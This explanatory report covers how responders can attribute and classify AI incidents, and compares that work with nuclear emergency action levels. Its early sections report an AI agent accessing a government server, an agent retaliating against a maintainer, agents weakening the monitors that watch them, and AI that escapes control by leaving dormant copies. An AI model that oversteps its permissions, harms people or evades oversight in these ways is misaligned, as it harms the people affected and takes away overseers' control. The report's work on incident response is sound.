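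OpenAI stated that its models "took actions we did not intend". The company was running the agent and would have looked better if an outsider had caused the breach, so its admission is fairly strong evidence that the agent did. A control incident breaches limits set by the operator, but the barriers the agent got around belonged to the Australian government, so applying the definition requires some interpretation. The access qualifies if OpenAI's own rules at least implicitly prohibited breaking into a government server, which is a reasonable assumption.

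Nobody could make a similar admission about an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a shared program. The agent researched the maintainer and made the attack after the maintainer rejected its code. Gomez and colleagues classify the case as misalignment by an autonomous agent, but list both its operator and the underlying model as unidentified. The attack looks like retaliation that nobody ordered, but it would look much the same from outside if an annoyed operator had told the agent to do it. Without the operator, investigators also can't find out what limits the agent had.

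### Who holds the evidence

The best evidence is usually the agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of what it read, wrote and did. Developers hold this record for the agents they host. If the trajectory contains a harmful order from the user, a person instructed the agent. If the order appears in a document the agent had just opened, an attacker probably hijacked the agent. If investigators find no such order anywhere, they have good reason to think the agent acted without instructions.

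The US agencies want companies to keep enough records to reconstruct an incident. According to National Law Review, these include tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs of the agent's actions and reasoning, the model's weights, earlier versions saved during training, and the test environment. They also include actions that the agent attempted but the controls rejected, which matter because an agent's success is harder to explain as a slip if it tried 30 blocked routes first than if it succeeded on its first attempt.

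The organisation that suffers the harm has its own audit logs, which show which account changed which file, and when. The hospital's logs contain the agent's account name, but an intruder with the password would have left the same name. Investigators can compare the logs with the developer's trajectory. If the trajectory contains matching commands at the same times, the agent made the changes. If it contains none, somebody else probably used the account, unless the trajectory is incomplete.

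The Mitiga co-founder advises organisations to keep their logs where agents can't reach them, because agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them. He would treat an agent's own account of events as a claim, not as evidence. The US agencies similarly recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with AI models from a different family. CISA's logging guidance also treats the output of an AI tool as derived data, not as an authoritative record of an event, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

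Records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. US federal agencies must keep their logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. That would have been long enough for the incidents that came to light in 2026, but not by much. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, so an affected company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none to compare with Google's account.

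The Medicare case shows that a victim can depend completely on the developer to learn of an incident. Australia's own systems did not detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed earlier activity and discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened. It notified the Australian government almost four weeks later, on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email the next day, told the country's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

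Officials in Canberra could not have raised the emergency tier before that email arrived, whatever criterion their plan used. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Because the company waited until it was sure, no one else could act on those findings while they were still uncertain.

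Gomez and colleagues describe a general problem they call detection asymmetry. Developers are almost the only ones who can see most kinds of AI incident early, but they have the least institutional incentive to report them. The researchers therefore favour mandatory reporting. But some evidence about causes lies outside AI companies. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a group of Russian influence campaigns that used AI to produce false news. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the developers could not have found the pattern even by pooling all their data.

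### Why repeating the event settles little

Engineers often find the cause of a software fault by reproducing it under the same conditions. That works less well with AI systems, which may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop named this as an obstacle to forensic work. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and one different choice early in a long task can lead an agent to take different actions later. The conditions also change. The agent may have deleted the file that led to its error, or a site owner may have rewritten a page the agent read.

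If the agent would repeat its harmful action in 8% of reruns, engineers would need 36 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it would repeat the action in 1 rerun in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. Twenty reruns without the harmful action would therefore be almost no evidence against such a rare fault, since an agent with the fault would pass all twenty 98% of the time.

A successful rerun shows that the model can take the action in those conditions, but an intruder with the password could still have been responsible for the original incident. Reruns are most useful when engineers have preserved the exact weights and environment. Engineers should use a sealed copy of the system, because an agent with access to the live one might do the same damage again.

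Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't observe the reasons for an AI system's decisions may be unable to grasp the scope of an incident, and that this could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". Developers who want to avoid needless shutdowns therefore have a commercial reason to keep good logs.

### From 5% to 94%

Responders can revise their estimate of the cause as evidence arrives. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. For each new piece of evidence, responders estimate how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiply the odds by that number.

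Suppose responders at the hospital initially think there is a 5% chance that the agent acted alone, or odds of 1 to 19. They then learn that the changes began a second after the agent finished its assigned task, when no employee was logged in. They judge this evidence to be six times as likely if the agent acted alone as under the other explanations combined. The odds become 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24%.

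The developer later sends its logs, which contain the commands that altered the records but no instruction from anyone to issue them. The responders judge these logs to be 50 times as likely if the agent acted alone as if it did not. This raises the odds that it acted alone to 300 to 19, a probability of about 94%.

All these numbers are invented, and the choice of prior has a large effect at first. With a prior of 1%, the timing alone would give about 6%, and with a prior of 20% it would give 60%. After the logs arrive, the three priors give about 75%, 94% and 99%. Disagreement about the prior therefore matters most in the first hours, when responders have little other evidence.

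The right prior depends on the setting. CISA reported in November 2026 that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, tools such as ARTEX and Cairn that direct AI agents to break into systems. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) lists federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators among those affected. If a power company detects an intrusion at machine speed, it should probably assume that a person sent the agent. A developer that sees the same activity coming from its own test environment should consider it much more likely that the agent acted without instructions.

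Responders can also make a mistake by multiplying the ratios for pieces of evidence that aren't independent. If the timing of the changes and the developer's log both depend on one faulty clock, the ratios of 6 and 50 partly count the same fact twice. If a person had told the agent to hide the instruction, its absence would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

US intelligence agencies address a related problem with Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015. The directive separates how likely a claim is from how much confidence analysts have in the basis for it. On its scale, a probability of 24% is "unlikely" and one of 94% is "very likely". Confidence depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning. The directive bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers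 tend to confuse them.

The term "attribution confidence" can be read as either the probability that an AI system caused the harm or the strength of the evidence behind that probability. Suppose two teams each put the chance that an agent acted alone at 24%. One team has only a timestamp, while the other has complete logs from both organisations and has interviewed the staff. The first team's estimate could change greatly after one call to the developer, so it should make that call before doing anything drastic. The second team has little left to learn, so it can decide now. A plan that records only the 24% would treat both teams the same way.

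### How much certainty each measure needs

The earlier rule, that the probability *p* of a real emergency must exceed *N* / (*N* + *M*), is easier to apply to a particular measure when *N* and *M* are expressed in terms of the measure's cost and the loss it would avert. *N* is the cost, which is wasted if there is no emergency. *M* is the avertable loss minus the cost, because failing to act in a real emergency incurs the loss but saves the cost. *N* + *M* is therefore the avertable loss, so a measure is worth taking when *p* exceeds its cost divided by that loss, or equivalently when *p* times the loss exceeds the cost.

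Suppose containing the agent at one hospital would cause a loss of 2 units and, if the agent is responsible for the harm, prevent a loss of 40. Containment is worthwhile when the probability that the agent is responsible is above 2 / 40, or 5%. Suspending the whole service would cause a loss of 200 and prevent a loss of 400, so it is worthwhile only above 50%. At the initial 5%, containment just breaks even. At 24%, responders should contain the agent, because that would prevent an expected loss of 9.6 and cause a loss of only 2. They should not suspend the service yet, because that would prevent an expected loss of 96 but cause a loss of 200. At 94%, they should suspend it.

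Once the hospital has contained its own agent, the case for suspending the service becomes slightly weaker. If the 400 units include the 40 that containment already averts, and the cost of 200 includes the 2 already spent, suspension averts another 360 units at a further cost of 198. The threshold for suspension therefore rises from 50% to 55%. This doesn't change the decision at 24% or 94%, but at 52% suspension would no longer be justified.

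The rule also shows why a single standard of proof for "an AI emergency" makes little sense. If responders needed to be 50% sure before doing anything, they would leave the hospital's agent running at 24%. If 5% were enough for any action, they would suspend the service in all 601 hospitals on a weak suspicion.

Each measure also has its own *p*, the chance that it will help. Containing the hospital's agent works whether the agent acted alone, an employee misdirected it or an attacker hijacked it. If containment includes changing the password, it also works against an intruder. Its *p* may therefore be close to 100% even when the chance that the agent acted alone is 5%. Suspending the model everywhere makes sense only if other hospitals share the danger, which is much less certain.

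### Gate, modifier, axis or guide

Planners could use attribution in at least four ways. The simplest is as a gate, where an event must have an AI cause before anyone considers its severity or spread. Gomez and colleagues put this gate at the start of their scheme and tried it on an alleged plot in India to make ricin, a deadly poison. The authorities had disrupted the plot. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology, so they discarded the case.

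That result is sensible if AI played no part. The police can deal with a poisoner without an international meeting about AI, and the scheme would soon become useless if it covered every crime committed by someone with a chatbot. But it escalates at once when an AI system helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The ricin plot never reached that test, because the gate comes first. If a chatbot did give the accused useful help, it may be giving the same help to others.

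In another discarded case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues judged that the AI system was a possible means of detecting the danger and not a cause of the harm. The gate excluded this case because of that judgment, whereas it excluded the ricin case without one, as if not knowing the cause meant that AI was not the cause.

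A better gate would have a third outcome, in which responders keep the case open and ask the developers to search their logs. The cost rule justifies this even on very little suspicion. If a search costs 1 unit and could avert a loss of 100 units by exposing a dangerous weakness in a model, a probability just above 1% is enough.

Attribution can also serve as a modifier that adjusts a rating responders have reached on other grounds. Gomez and colleagues partly do this by attaching a level of confidence to the answer at their gate. They considered making attribution confidence a separate criterion but decided that a modifier would be simpler to use. A plan might, for instance, lower the tier by one step when AI involvement is only possible. But the final rating may then hide the reason for it. A moderate harm that an AI system certainly caused and a disaster that it might have caused could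 both end up in tier two, although the disaster needs urgent investigation and the moderate harm mainly needs repair.

Reporting attribution separately from severity avoids this. Responders would report a severity of 4, a 24% chance of uninstructed action, and low confidence in the basis for that estimate. They could then revise the attribution when new logs arrive without reassessing the injuries. But someone still has to make a decision from the separate values, and people who are short of time may prefer a single number.

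Attribution is most useful as a guide to which response fits. The same damage can call for different measures depending on how it came about:

| Cause | Danger to other users of the model | Measures likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A person directed the agent | Low, unless the same person runs other agents | Close that person's accounts and block their access |
| An attacker hijacked the agent with planted text | High wherever agents read the same text | Remove the text and keep agents away from untrusted documents |
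| The agent exploited a human mistake | High wherever others have made the same mistake | Correct the setting and narrow the agent's permissions |
| The agent acted uninstructed without such an opening | Possibly high everywhere | Restrict the model itself, or suspend it |

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control in catastrophes where people would find it extremely costly to regain control. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against human oversight. In accidental loss of control, no system is trying to escape, but people have come to depend on AI too heavily, or many systems are interacting faster than anyone can supervise. An example would be a run of automated trades that drains a financial market before anyone can intervene.

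He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic interventions prepared in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse. Operators can reset them quickly once the chain of events has been broken. Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines and a quick reset could let it start again.

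Accidents can be hard to distinguish from deliberate harm. Gruetzemacher describes accidents in which many entrenched systems coordinate in ways that resemble an adversary's behaviour, and he leaves detection and verification outside his framework. Gomez and colleagues excluded intent from their criteria partly because responders can rarely determine it in the first assessment. The International Health Regulations likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

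These positions are compatible if responders decide about intent later. They can trip a circuit breaker in the first minutes without knowing whether the system is hostile, because disconnecting it helps either way. They need to know before they reconnect it. If they mistake an accident for an attack, they will keep a useful service off for too long, and the opposite mistake may lead them to release the system they had just contained.

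### Emergency powers and the cost of waiting

Governments can take much more drastic measures than developers can, so there is a strong case for requiring more evidence before they use them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that US governors should not invoke emergency powers over AI without "objective, verifiable findings". Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a company's internal warning that no independent party had examined. The findings might come from a technical body with no ties to the company whose system was involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within, say, 14 days. Lawmakers would also decide in advance which powers governors could use against an AI incident.

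The worry behind this is reasonable, because many state laws define a disaster to include almost any "man-made" threat to life or property, and some then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Several states limited such powers only after governors had used them in the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania voters capped disaster declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The cost rule also requires a high probability for measures this burdensome.

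Gruetzemacher similarly would require "extremely high-confidence verification" before the most extreme response he considers, an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, because it would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. But he concedes that such verification may be unlikely to come quickly, and suggests that the shutdown may be more reasonable as a last resort.

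Waiting for verification can allow more harm to occur, a risk that the Cato Institute largely leaves aside. Help Net Security reports that an intruder using AI agents can go from first gaining access to stealing data within minutes. Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline may take an hour. An independent body would take even longer, because it would have to obtain the logs, check them and agree on a finding.

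Suppose again that responders must decide whether to suspend the whole service, which would cause a loss of 200 units but avert a loss of 400 if the emergency is real. If the chance that it is real is 60%, suspending the service now has an expected benefit of 40 units, because 60% of 400 is 240. Suppose also that investigators could settle the question by tomorrow, and that a tenth of the 400 units would be lost in the meantime. If the emergency proved real, suspension tomorrow would avert a loss of 360, for a net gain of 160. If it proved false, responders would leave the service running and lose nothing. The expected benefit of waiting is 60% of 160, or 96 units, so waiting is better than suspending now. If half the loss would happen overnight, suspension tomorrow would gain nothing, so responders should act now. In this example, they should wait only if less than a third of the loss would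 happen before the answer arrives.

Requiring findings before an emergency is declared is therefore sound when harm builds slowly or can be contained without much disruption, but dangerous when most of the harm comes in the first hours. The Cato Institute accepts that governors may need to act in those hours and says its reforms would not stop them. That is hard to reconcile with requiring findings before any declaration, unless the early response uses only ordinary powers. A law could resolve the conflict by allowing a narrow, reversible measure for a few days on the available evidence, and requiring independent findings before a governor extended or widened it.

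An independent body would also depend on records that the developer holds. If emergency measures required the body's findings, the developer could delay those measures by handing over its logs slowly. The law could remove that advantage by keeping the temporary restriction on the developer's system in force until the logs arrived.

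## Emergency action levels at nuclear plants

Operators at an American nuclear plant can declare an emergency before they know what caused it. If the reactor is losing cooling water, they have to make the same declaration whether a pipe cracked, a valve jammed or a technician made a mistake. They compare their instrument readings with a list of conditions that engineers drew up in advance, each assigned to one of four levels of emergency. The industry calls these conditions emergency action levels, or EALs. Regulators made them standard after an accident in which operators took almost three hours to declare an emergency.

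### The slow declarations at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power to open the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The cooling system lost some 32,000 gallons of water in the first 100 minutes, over a third of its capacity, and part of the core melted.

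NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says the first declaration, a "site emergency", came at 6:50 a.m. The operators declared a general emergency at 7:24. The director of the emergency radio network in York County heard about it at 7:27 and filed an official protest about the delay. According to NIRS, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American plants, learned of the accident only at 7:50.

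Poor planning made things worse. Some of the written plans differed on how to classify accidents and whom to notify. No community within five miles had its own emergency plan.

Two days later, officials still disagreed about what kind of evidence should decide the response. Pennsylvania's radiation bureau told the governor on the Friday that measured radiation levels did not require protective action. The same morning, the NRC's chairman recommended advising pregnant women and young children to leave, because he was worried about what the plant might release next. The governor gave that advice at about 12:30 p.m. Radiation outside the plant stayed low, and NRC staff had recommended an evacuation that day based on partly wrong information. Waiting for high readings would have been risky too. The NRC expected to give a few hours' notice of any evacuation, but local hospitals estimated they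 would need much longer to move their patients.

The NRC issued its first guidance on EALs later in 1979. In November 1980 it published a fuller version, NUREG-0654, jointly with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025). NUREG-0654 listed the events that should put a plant in each emergency class, and left each operator to work out which readings on its own instruments would indicate them. Plants now adapt model EALs from NEI 99-01, industry guidance whose sixth revision is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012). Non-passive reactors, which include nearly all American ones, have safety systems that depend on pumps and power.

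### Four classes and what each sets in motion

| Class | State of the plant | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining, or someone has threatened the plant's security. Staff expect no release that needs an outside response | Operating staff get ready, and the plant notifies the authorities |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may do so. Any release should be a small fraction of federal dose guides | Emergency staff become available, and the authorities receive current information on the plant |
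| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have suffered major failures, or probably will. Doses beyond the site boundary should stay within the guides | Staff open the response centres, monitoring teams go out, and the people needed for an evacuation near the site go to their posts |
| General emergency | The core is badly damaged or melting, or soon will be, and the containment may fail. Doses may exceed the guides well beyond the site | The authorities begin protective actions for the public that they planned in advance, such as evacuation |

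Each class adds measures to the one before, unlike the WHO's phases 5 and 6, which had the same instructions for a country that already had outbreaks. The least disruptive measures come first. By the time of a site area emergency, the people who would help with an evacuation are at their posts, but nobody has had to leave home. If the operators then regain control, the early response has led to some overtime and worry. Evacuation can injure people, and the Nuclear Energy Institute gives this as a reason not to classify an event too high.

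### From a reading to a declaration

The scheme separates an event from the evidence for it. An initiating condition is an event or plant state that meets the definition of one of the four classes, such as a release of radioactive gas that would give someone off-site a dose above a set level. The EAL is the observable threshold that shows the condition exists, such as a certain reading on a named monitor for 15 minutes. Two plants can have different EALs for the same initiating condition because they have different monitors in different places.

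Suppose a boiling-water reactor is running at full power when its water level starts to fall at 2 a.m. The reactor shuts down and emergency pumps start, but by 2:20 the operators can see from the instruments that they can't keep the water above the top of the fuel.

The operators first have to be sure that the reading is real, so they might compare it with a second gauge or send someone to look. The Nuclear Energy Institute requires "no doubt" that the instrument works or that the condition exists. But the operators don't need to be sure why the water is falling, or that anyone will be harmed.

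Next the operators check the plant's operating mode, such as full power, cold shutdown or refuelling. Workers open the reactor vessel on purpose during refuelling, so an EAL that treated an open cooling system as an emergency would apply every time the plant refuelled. The operators go by the mode the plant was in when the event began, so they still use the EALs for full power even though this reactor has since shut down.

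They then look up the condition on a wall chart or in a procedure. If they can't keep the water level above the fuel, the plant is in a site area emergency. The NRC requires plants to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after the indications become available, so the declaration is due by 2:35. Under a separate rule, the plant then has another 15 minutes to notify state and local agencies, so they should know by 2:50.

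Operators may not use the first 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. If an EAL requires a condition to last for a set time, they should declare as soon as they can see that it will probably last that long. If they discover a radioactive release and don't know when it started, they assume that it has already lasted that long. For an EAL that depends on a laboratory test or a calculation, the 15 minutes start only when they have the result.

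Some emergencies will not match any EAL. The emergency director, who has the authority at the plant to classify the event, then compares its actual or likely effects with the definitions of the four classes and chooses the one that reasonably fits. The director should also declare an emergency early if an EAL is about to be met. This judgement matters most at the upper levels, where a few extra minutes can help people leave. It may be hardest at the start, when control room staff have other critical tasks and little help. Later, directors in separate response centres have more time and usually some advisers.

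If a plant meets several emergency action levels at once, it declares the highest emergency class among them. Two alerts do not add up to a site area emergency, even at two different reactors on the same site.

### Symptoms, events and barriers

The Nuclear Energy Institute distinguishes three kinds of emergency action level (EAL). Symptom-based EALs use quantities that instruments can measure over a range, such as core temperature, water level or radiation. Event-based EALs use specific events, such as an earthquake, a toxic gas release or a reactor's failure to shut down automatically. Barrier-based EALs use a special group of symptoms that show how well the plant is containing its radioactive material.

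A reactor has three main barriers against a release of radioactive material: the cladding, which is the metal tube around the fuel pellets; the coolant system, which is the sealed circuit that carries water past the fuel; and the containment, which is the strong structure around the reactor. Any one of them, if intact, should prevent a large release. Operators judge whether each barrier is intact, potentially lost or lost. A barrier is potentially lost when conditions threaten it but it may still be holding.

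For a plant that was hot or running when the trouble began, the rules are:

- **Alert:** the cladding or the coolant system is lost or potentially lost.
- **Site area emergency:** any two barriers are lost or potentially lost.
- **General emergency:** any two barriers are lost, and the third is lost or potentially lost.

The table applies these rules to some of the possible combinations.

| Cladding | Coolant system | Containment | Class under the barrier rules |
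|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Lost | None |
| Potentially lost | Intact | Intact | Alert |
| Intact | Lost | Intact | Alert |
| Intact | Potentially lost | Potentially lost | Site area emergency |
| Lost | Lost | Intact | Site area emergency |
| Potentially lost | Potentially lost | Potentially lost | Site area emergency |
| Lost | Potentially lost | Potentially lost | Site area emergency |
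| Lost | Lost | Potentially lost | General emergency |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | General emergency |

Three barriers with three possible states make 27 combinations. Four of them give a general emergency, 16 a site area emergency, four an alert, and three no class. The scheme gives the containment less weight than the other two barriers, which makes sense because a damaged containment releases little while the cladding and the coolant system still hold the radioactive material. Other EALs may still classify damage to the containment alone as an unusual event.

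Each "loss" or "potential loss" has an observable threshold. For example, the cladding counts as lost if the coolant's radioactivity exceeds 300 microcuries per gram in iodine-131 equivalent, which corresponds to damage to roughly 2% to 5% of the cladding. The containment counts as lost if its pressure rises and then drops rapidly without explanation, or if operators vent it under their emergency procedures, even if they do so to prevent something worse.

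Operators at the boiling-water reactor declared a site area emergency because they couldn't keep the water above the top of the fuel. That counts as the loss of one barrier, the coolant system, and the potential loss of another, the cladding. If the water keeps falling, their procedures may require them to flood the containment. If so, the cladding counts as lost and the containment as potentially lost, and the plant moves to a general emergency even if nobody outside has received any radiation.

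A plant with a badly damaged core soon reaches the top class, even if its containment is sound. Engineers can't reliably predict whether a containment will survive a severe core accident, so a high enough radiation reading inside it counts as a potential loss of the containment. With the other two barriers already lost, this potential loss is enough for a general emergency.

### Thresholds for radiation dose

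Plants also have EALs based on the dose that a release would give to someone at or beyond the site boundary. These apply in every operating mode and cover accidents that the barrier rules may miss, such as one in the pool that holds used fuel. They include a separate dose threshold for the thyroid, which absorbs radioactive iodine.

| Class | Whole-body dose | Thyroid dose |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | More than 10 millirem | More than 50 millirem |
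| Site area emergency | More than 100 millirem | More than 500 millirem |
| General emergency | More than 1,000 millirem | More than 5,000 millirem |

The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources, so the alert threshold equals about six days of that exposure. The top threshold of 1,000 millirem is the lower end of the range in which federal guides recommend protecting the public early in an accident. The two lower thresholds are 10% and 1% of the top one.

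Because each threshold is ten times the one before, the lower classes give useful warning of a release that grows exponentially. If the projected dose doubles every hour, it takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes to go from each class to the next, but if it doubles every ten minutes, it takes only 33 minutes. At the faster rate, a plant that used both of its 15-minute limits in full would notify the state of an alert about 3 minutes before the dose reached the threshold for a site area emergency.

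Staff have to estimate the dose because nobody has received it yet. At first they rely on radiation monitors, using dose figures that engineers worked out in advance for given readings by assuming certain weather and a certain mix of radioactive substances. Once staff have a calculation that uses the actual weather, they use that instead. Teams with portable instruments can also check radiation levels outside the site.

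The barrier and dose thresholds overlap on purpose, and the plant declares the higher class when the two indicate different ones. For example, if the barriers indicate a site area emergency but the calculated dose is above 1,000 millirem, the plant declares a general emergency.

### What the 2024 revision changed

The industry finished the seventh revision of NEI 99-01 in September 2024, and the NRC endorsed it a year later. The three dose thresholds stayed the same. Many of the changes removed or downgraded triggers near the bottom of the scale, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 7 Change Summary* (2024).

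Under the sixth revision, for example, a plant had to declare an unusual event if it released radioactivity at more than twice its permitted limit for an hour. The industry dropped this trigger because staff could deal with such a release without an emergency plan. It also downgraded radiation that blocks access to important equipment from an alert to an unusual event, because an alert calls in the whole emergency organisation, which is seldom needed for this problem. Outsiders may be wary of such changes because the companies that run the plants have an obvious interest in declaring fewer emergencies, but the industry gave a specific reason for each change.

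Another deletion shows that a trigger can look precise and still be of little use. The sixth revision included an alert based on samples of radioactive liquid. Staff would have had to collect the samples outdoors and analyse them in a laboratory, which might have taken several hours. The Nuclear Energy Institute now concedes that this EAL, which had been in the guidance for 12 years, had not been vetted sufficiently.

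The seventh revision also changes the rules for brief conditions, which can end before anyone has classified them. Under the sixth revision, if a reactor failed to shut down automatically and an operator then shut it down by hand, the plant still had to declare an emergency. If the pumps that supply water to the steam generators also failed to start, that threatened both the cladding and the coolant system. But if an operator started the pumps by hand before anyone declared a site area emergency, the plant classified only the failed shutdown. There is some logic to this, since a pump that now works no longer threatens the public, whereas the failed shutdown exposed a fault in a vital safety system. The seventh revision removes the separate section on short-lived events because it was "potentially confusing" and moves its main points to the section on transient conditions.

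The sixth revision requires no declaration if staff discover that a condition met an EAL only after the condition has ended. The plant instead reports the condition to the NRC within an hour of the discovery. Declaring an emergency at that point would send people to their posts unnecessarily, but the regulator still needs to know about the missed condition.

Plants sometimes also have to withdraw a declaration, perhaps because a faulty sensor prompted it. The sixth revision only referred operators to the NRC's reporting guidance for this. The seventh gives fuller advice that takes account of experience at plants. The section's heading now refers to retracting the notification of a declaration rather than the declaration itself.

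### Plant condition, cause and hostile action

Potential severity is the criterion closest to the one the nuclear scheme uses. Operators classify the plant by its present condition and the release it could lead to. They can do so with some confidence because engineers have studied how accidents unfold in particular designs, whereas nobody has comparable studies of how AI agents fail. Studies of several nuclear plants showed, for instance, that a long loss of all alternating-current power contributes heavily to the risk of core damage. The sixth revision therefore makes such a loss a site area emergency after 15 minutes if the reactor is hot, even though the fuel may still be undamaged.

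Spread plays almost no part in setting the emergency class. If three reactors on one site each meet the conditions for a general emergency, the class is the same as for one reactor, although the possible release is much larger. This is less of a problem than it would be lower on the scale, because the top class already starts the protective actions. How far those actions should extend is a separate decision.

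The cause of an event matters very little for most EALs. A loss of power that lasts 15 minutes gets the same class whether a storm, a fire or an electrician caused it. The dose thresholds apply to releases "from whatever cause". Event-based EALs for earthquakes and toxic gas do name a cause, because it may damage the plant or keep staff from working, but nobody has to work out who is to blame.

The main exception is hostile action, meaning an attack on the plant or the people in it. An attack on the land the company controls around the plant counts as an alert, even if it has damaged nothing. An attack inside the fenced area closer to the reactor is a site area emergency. It becomes a general emergency if the attackers take physical control of the plant or disable key safety functions. The industry set out these provisions more formally in 2008, in the fifth revision of NEI 99-01.

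An attack is a reasonable exception because an attacker, unlike a cracked pipe, may deliberately target the backup pump next. The current condition of the barriers is then a poor guide to their condition an hour later. Staff still don't have to identify the attackers or their motive, and a guard can usually recognise an armed assault more quickly than an investigator can trace a command through a computer system.

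### Rating an accident afterwards

The four classes are separate from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), though people often confuse the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced INES in 1990. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Officials use it to tell the public how serious an event was, based on its effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety measures. Three Mile Island is rated level 5 and Chernobyl level 7.

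An INES rating can wait for better information because no response depends on it. On 12 March 2011, the day after a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japanese officials provisionally rated the accident at level 4. They raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. On the evening of 12 March, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. If that order had depended on a rating of 7, it would have come a month later.

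### How accurately operators classify emergencies

The NRC measures how well plants make these decisions with an indicator called drill and exercise performance. This is the percentage of classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public that staff made correctly and on time over the previous two years. It includes real emergencies, but most of the decisions come from drills. Plants submit data for this and other indicators every quarter, and inspectors check the data, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicators*. Under the NRC's thresholds, a plant's rating falls from green to white below 90%, and to yellow below 70%. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001) explains that crossing a threshold is a sign that the NRC may need to inspect the plant more closely.

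A plant can be rated green even if its staff classify emergencies quite poorly, because the indicator combines three kinds of decision. Suppose a plant makes 100 of these decisions in two years, 30 of them classifications. If its staff get ten classifications wrong and everything else right, the plant scores 90% and stays green, although they misclassified a third of the emergencies.

Drills are also easier to score than accidents. A drill follows a written scenario, so there is a correct emergency class and a time by which staff should have declared it. NRC (2026) instructs inspectors reviewing an exercise to study the scenario and the criteria for timely, accurate decisions. A real accident may involve a fault that no scenario writer thought of, and staff may not realise for hours that it has begun.

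In the best-known late classification, at Three Mile Island, operators declared the first emergency 2 hours and 50 minutes after the valve stuck. Today's limit is 15 minutes, but the clock starts only when operators have indications that an EAL has been exceeded, and the operators at Three Mile Island misread some of the most important indications. A plant can therefore meet the limit and still declare an emergency hours after it began. The accident happened before the current scheme existed and is not evidence of how well the scheme performs. American plants did not have to declare another general emergency in the following four decades, so staff have practised using the top class almost entirely in exercises.

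### Broken instruments and unforeseen accidents

The light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island was working properly, but it showed whether the valve had power, and they wanted to know whether it was closed. An EAL that relied on that light would have failed in the same way. According to NIRS, the control-room printer had also fallen an hour behind the alarms, and an operator cleared the backlog, which destroyed nearly all the data from a 90-minute period that might have helped them.

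The Nuclear Energy Institute has several rules to make such failures less likely. Engineers should set each threshold within the range where the instrument is accurate. They should not use a reading such as "off-scale high", because operators may be unable to tell whether the gauge is broken. Where they can, they should include more than one kind of evidence. For example, if a reactor in cold shutdown loses its water gauges, operators can look for water collecting in tanks and drains, or for rising radiation above the core.

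Missing information can count as a bad sign. If operators at a boiling-water reactor can't determine the water level, the barrier rules treat the water as having fallen below the top of the fuel. The plant goes to a site area emergency because its staff can't show that the fuel is covered. This will sometimes produce a false alarm, but otherwise a plant could stay at a lower emergency level because its gauges had failed. A malfunction can also be informative. After Three Mile Island, researchers found that the neutron detectors at pressurised-water reactors behave erratically when the core is uncovered, and operators now look for erratic readings as one of the signs.

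It is harder to prepare for an accident that nobody has imagined, and detailed triggers for a drained fuel pool came only after an accident had drawn attention to the danger. Before 2011, American plants had no EALs that used reliable long-range water-level gauges in the pools where they store used fuel. During the Fukushima accident, the plant lost the power it needed to cool its pools, although enough water remained to protect the fuel. A year later the NRC ordered American plants to install better gauges, and the industry added three EALs that use them. Under one of these, a plant declares a general emergency if it can't restore the water to a specified low level within 60 minutes.

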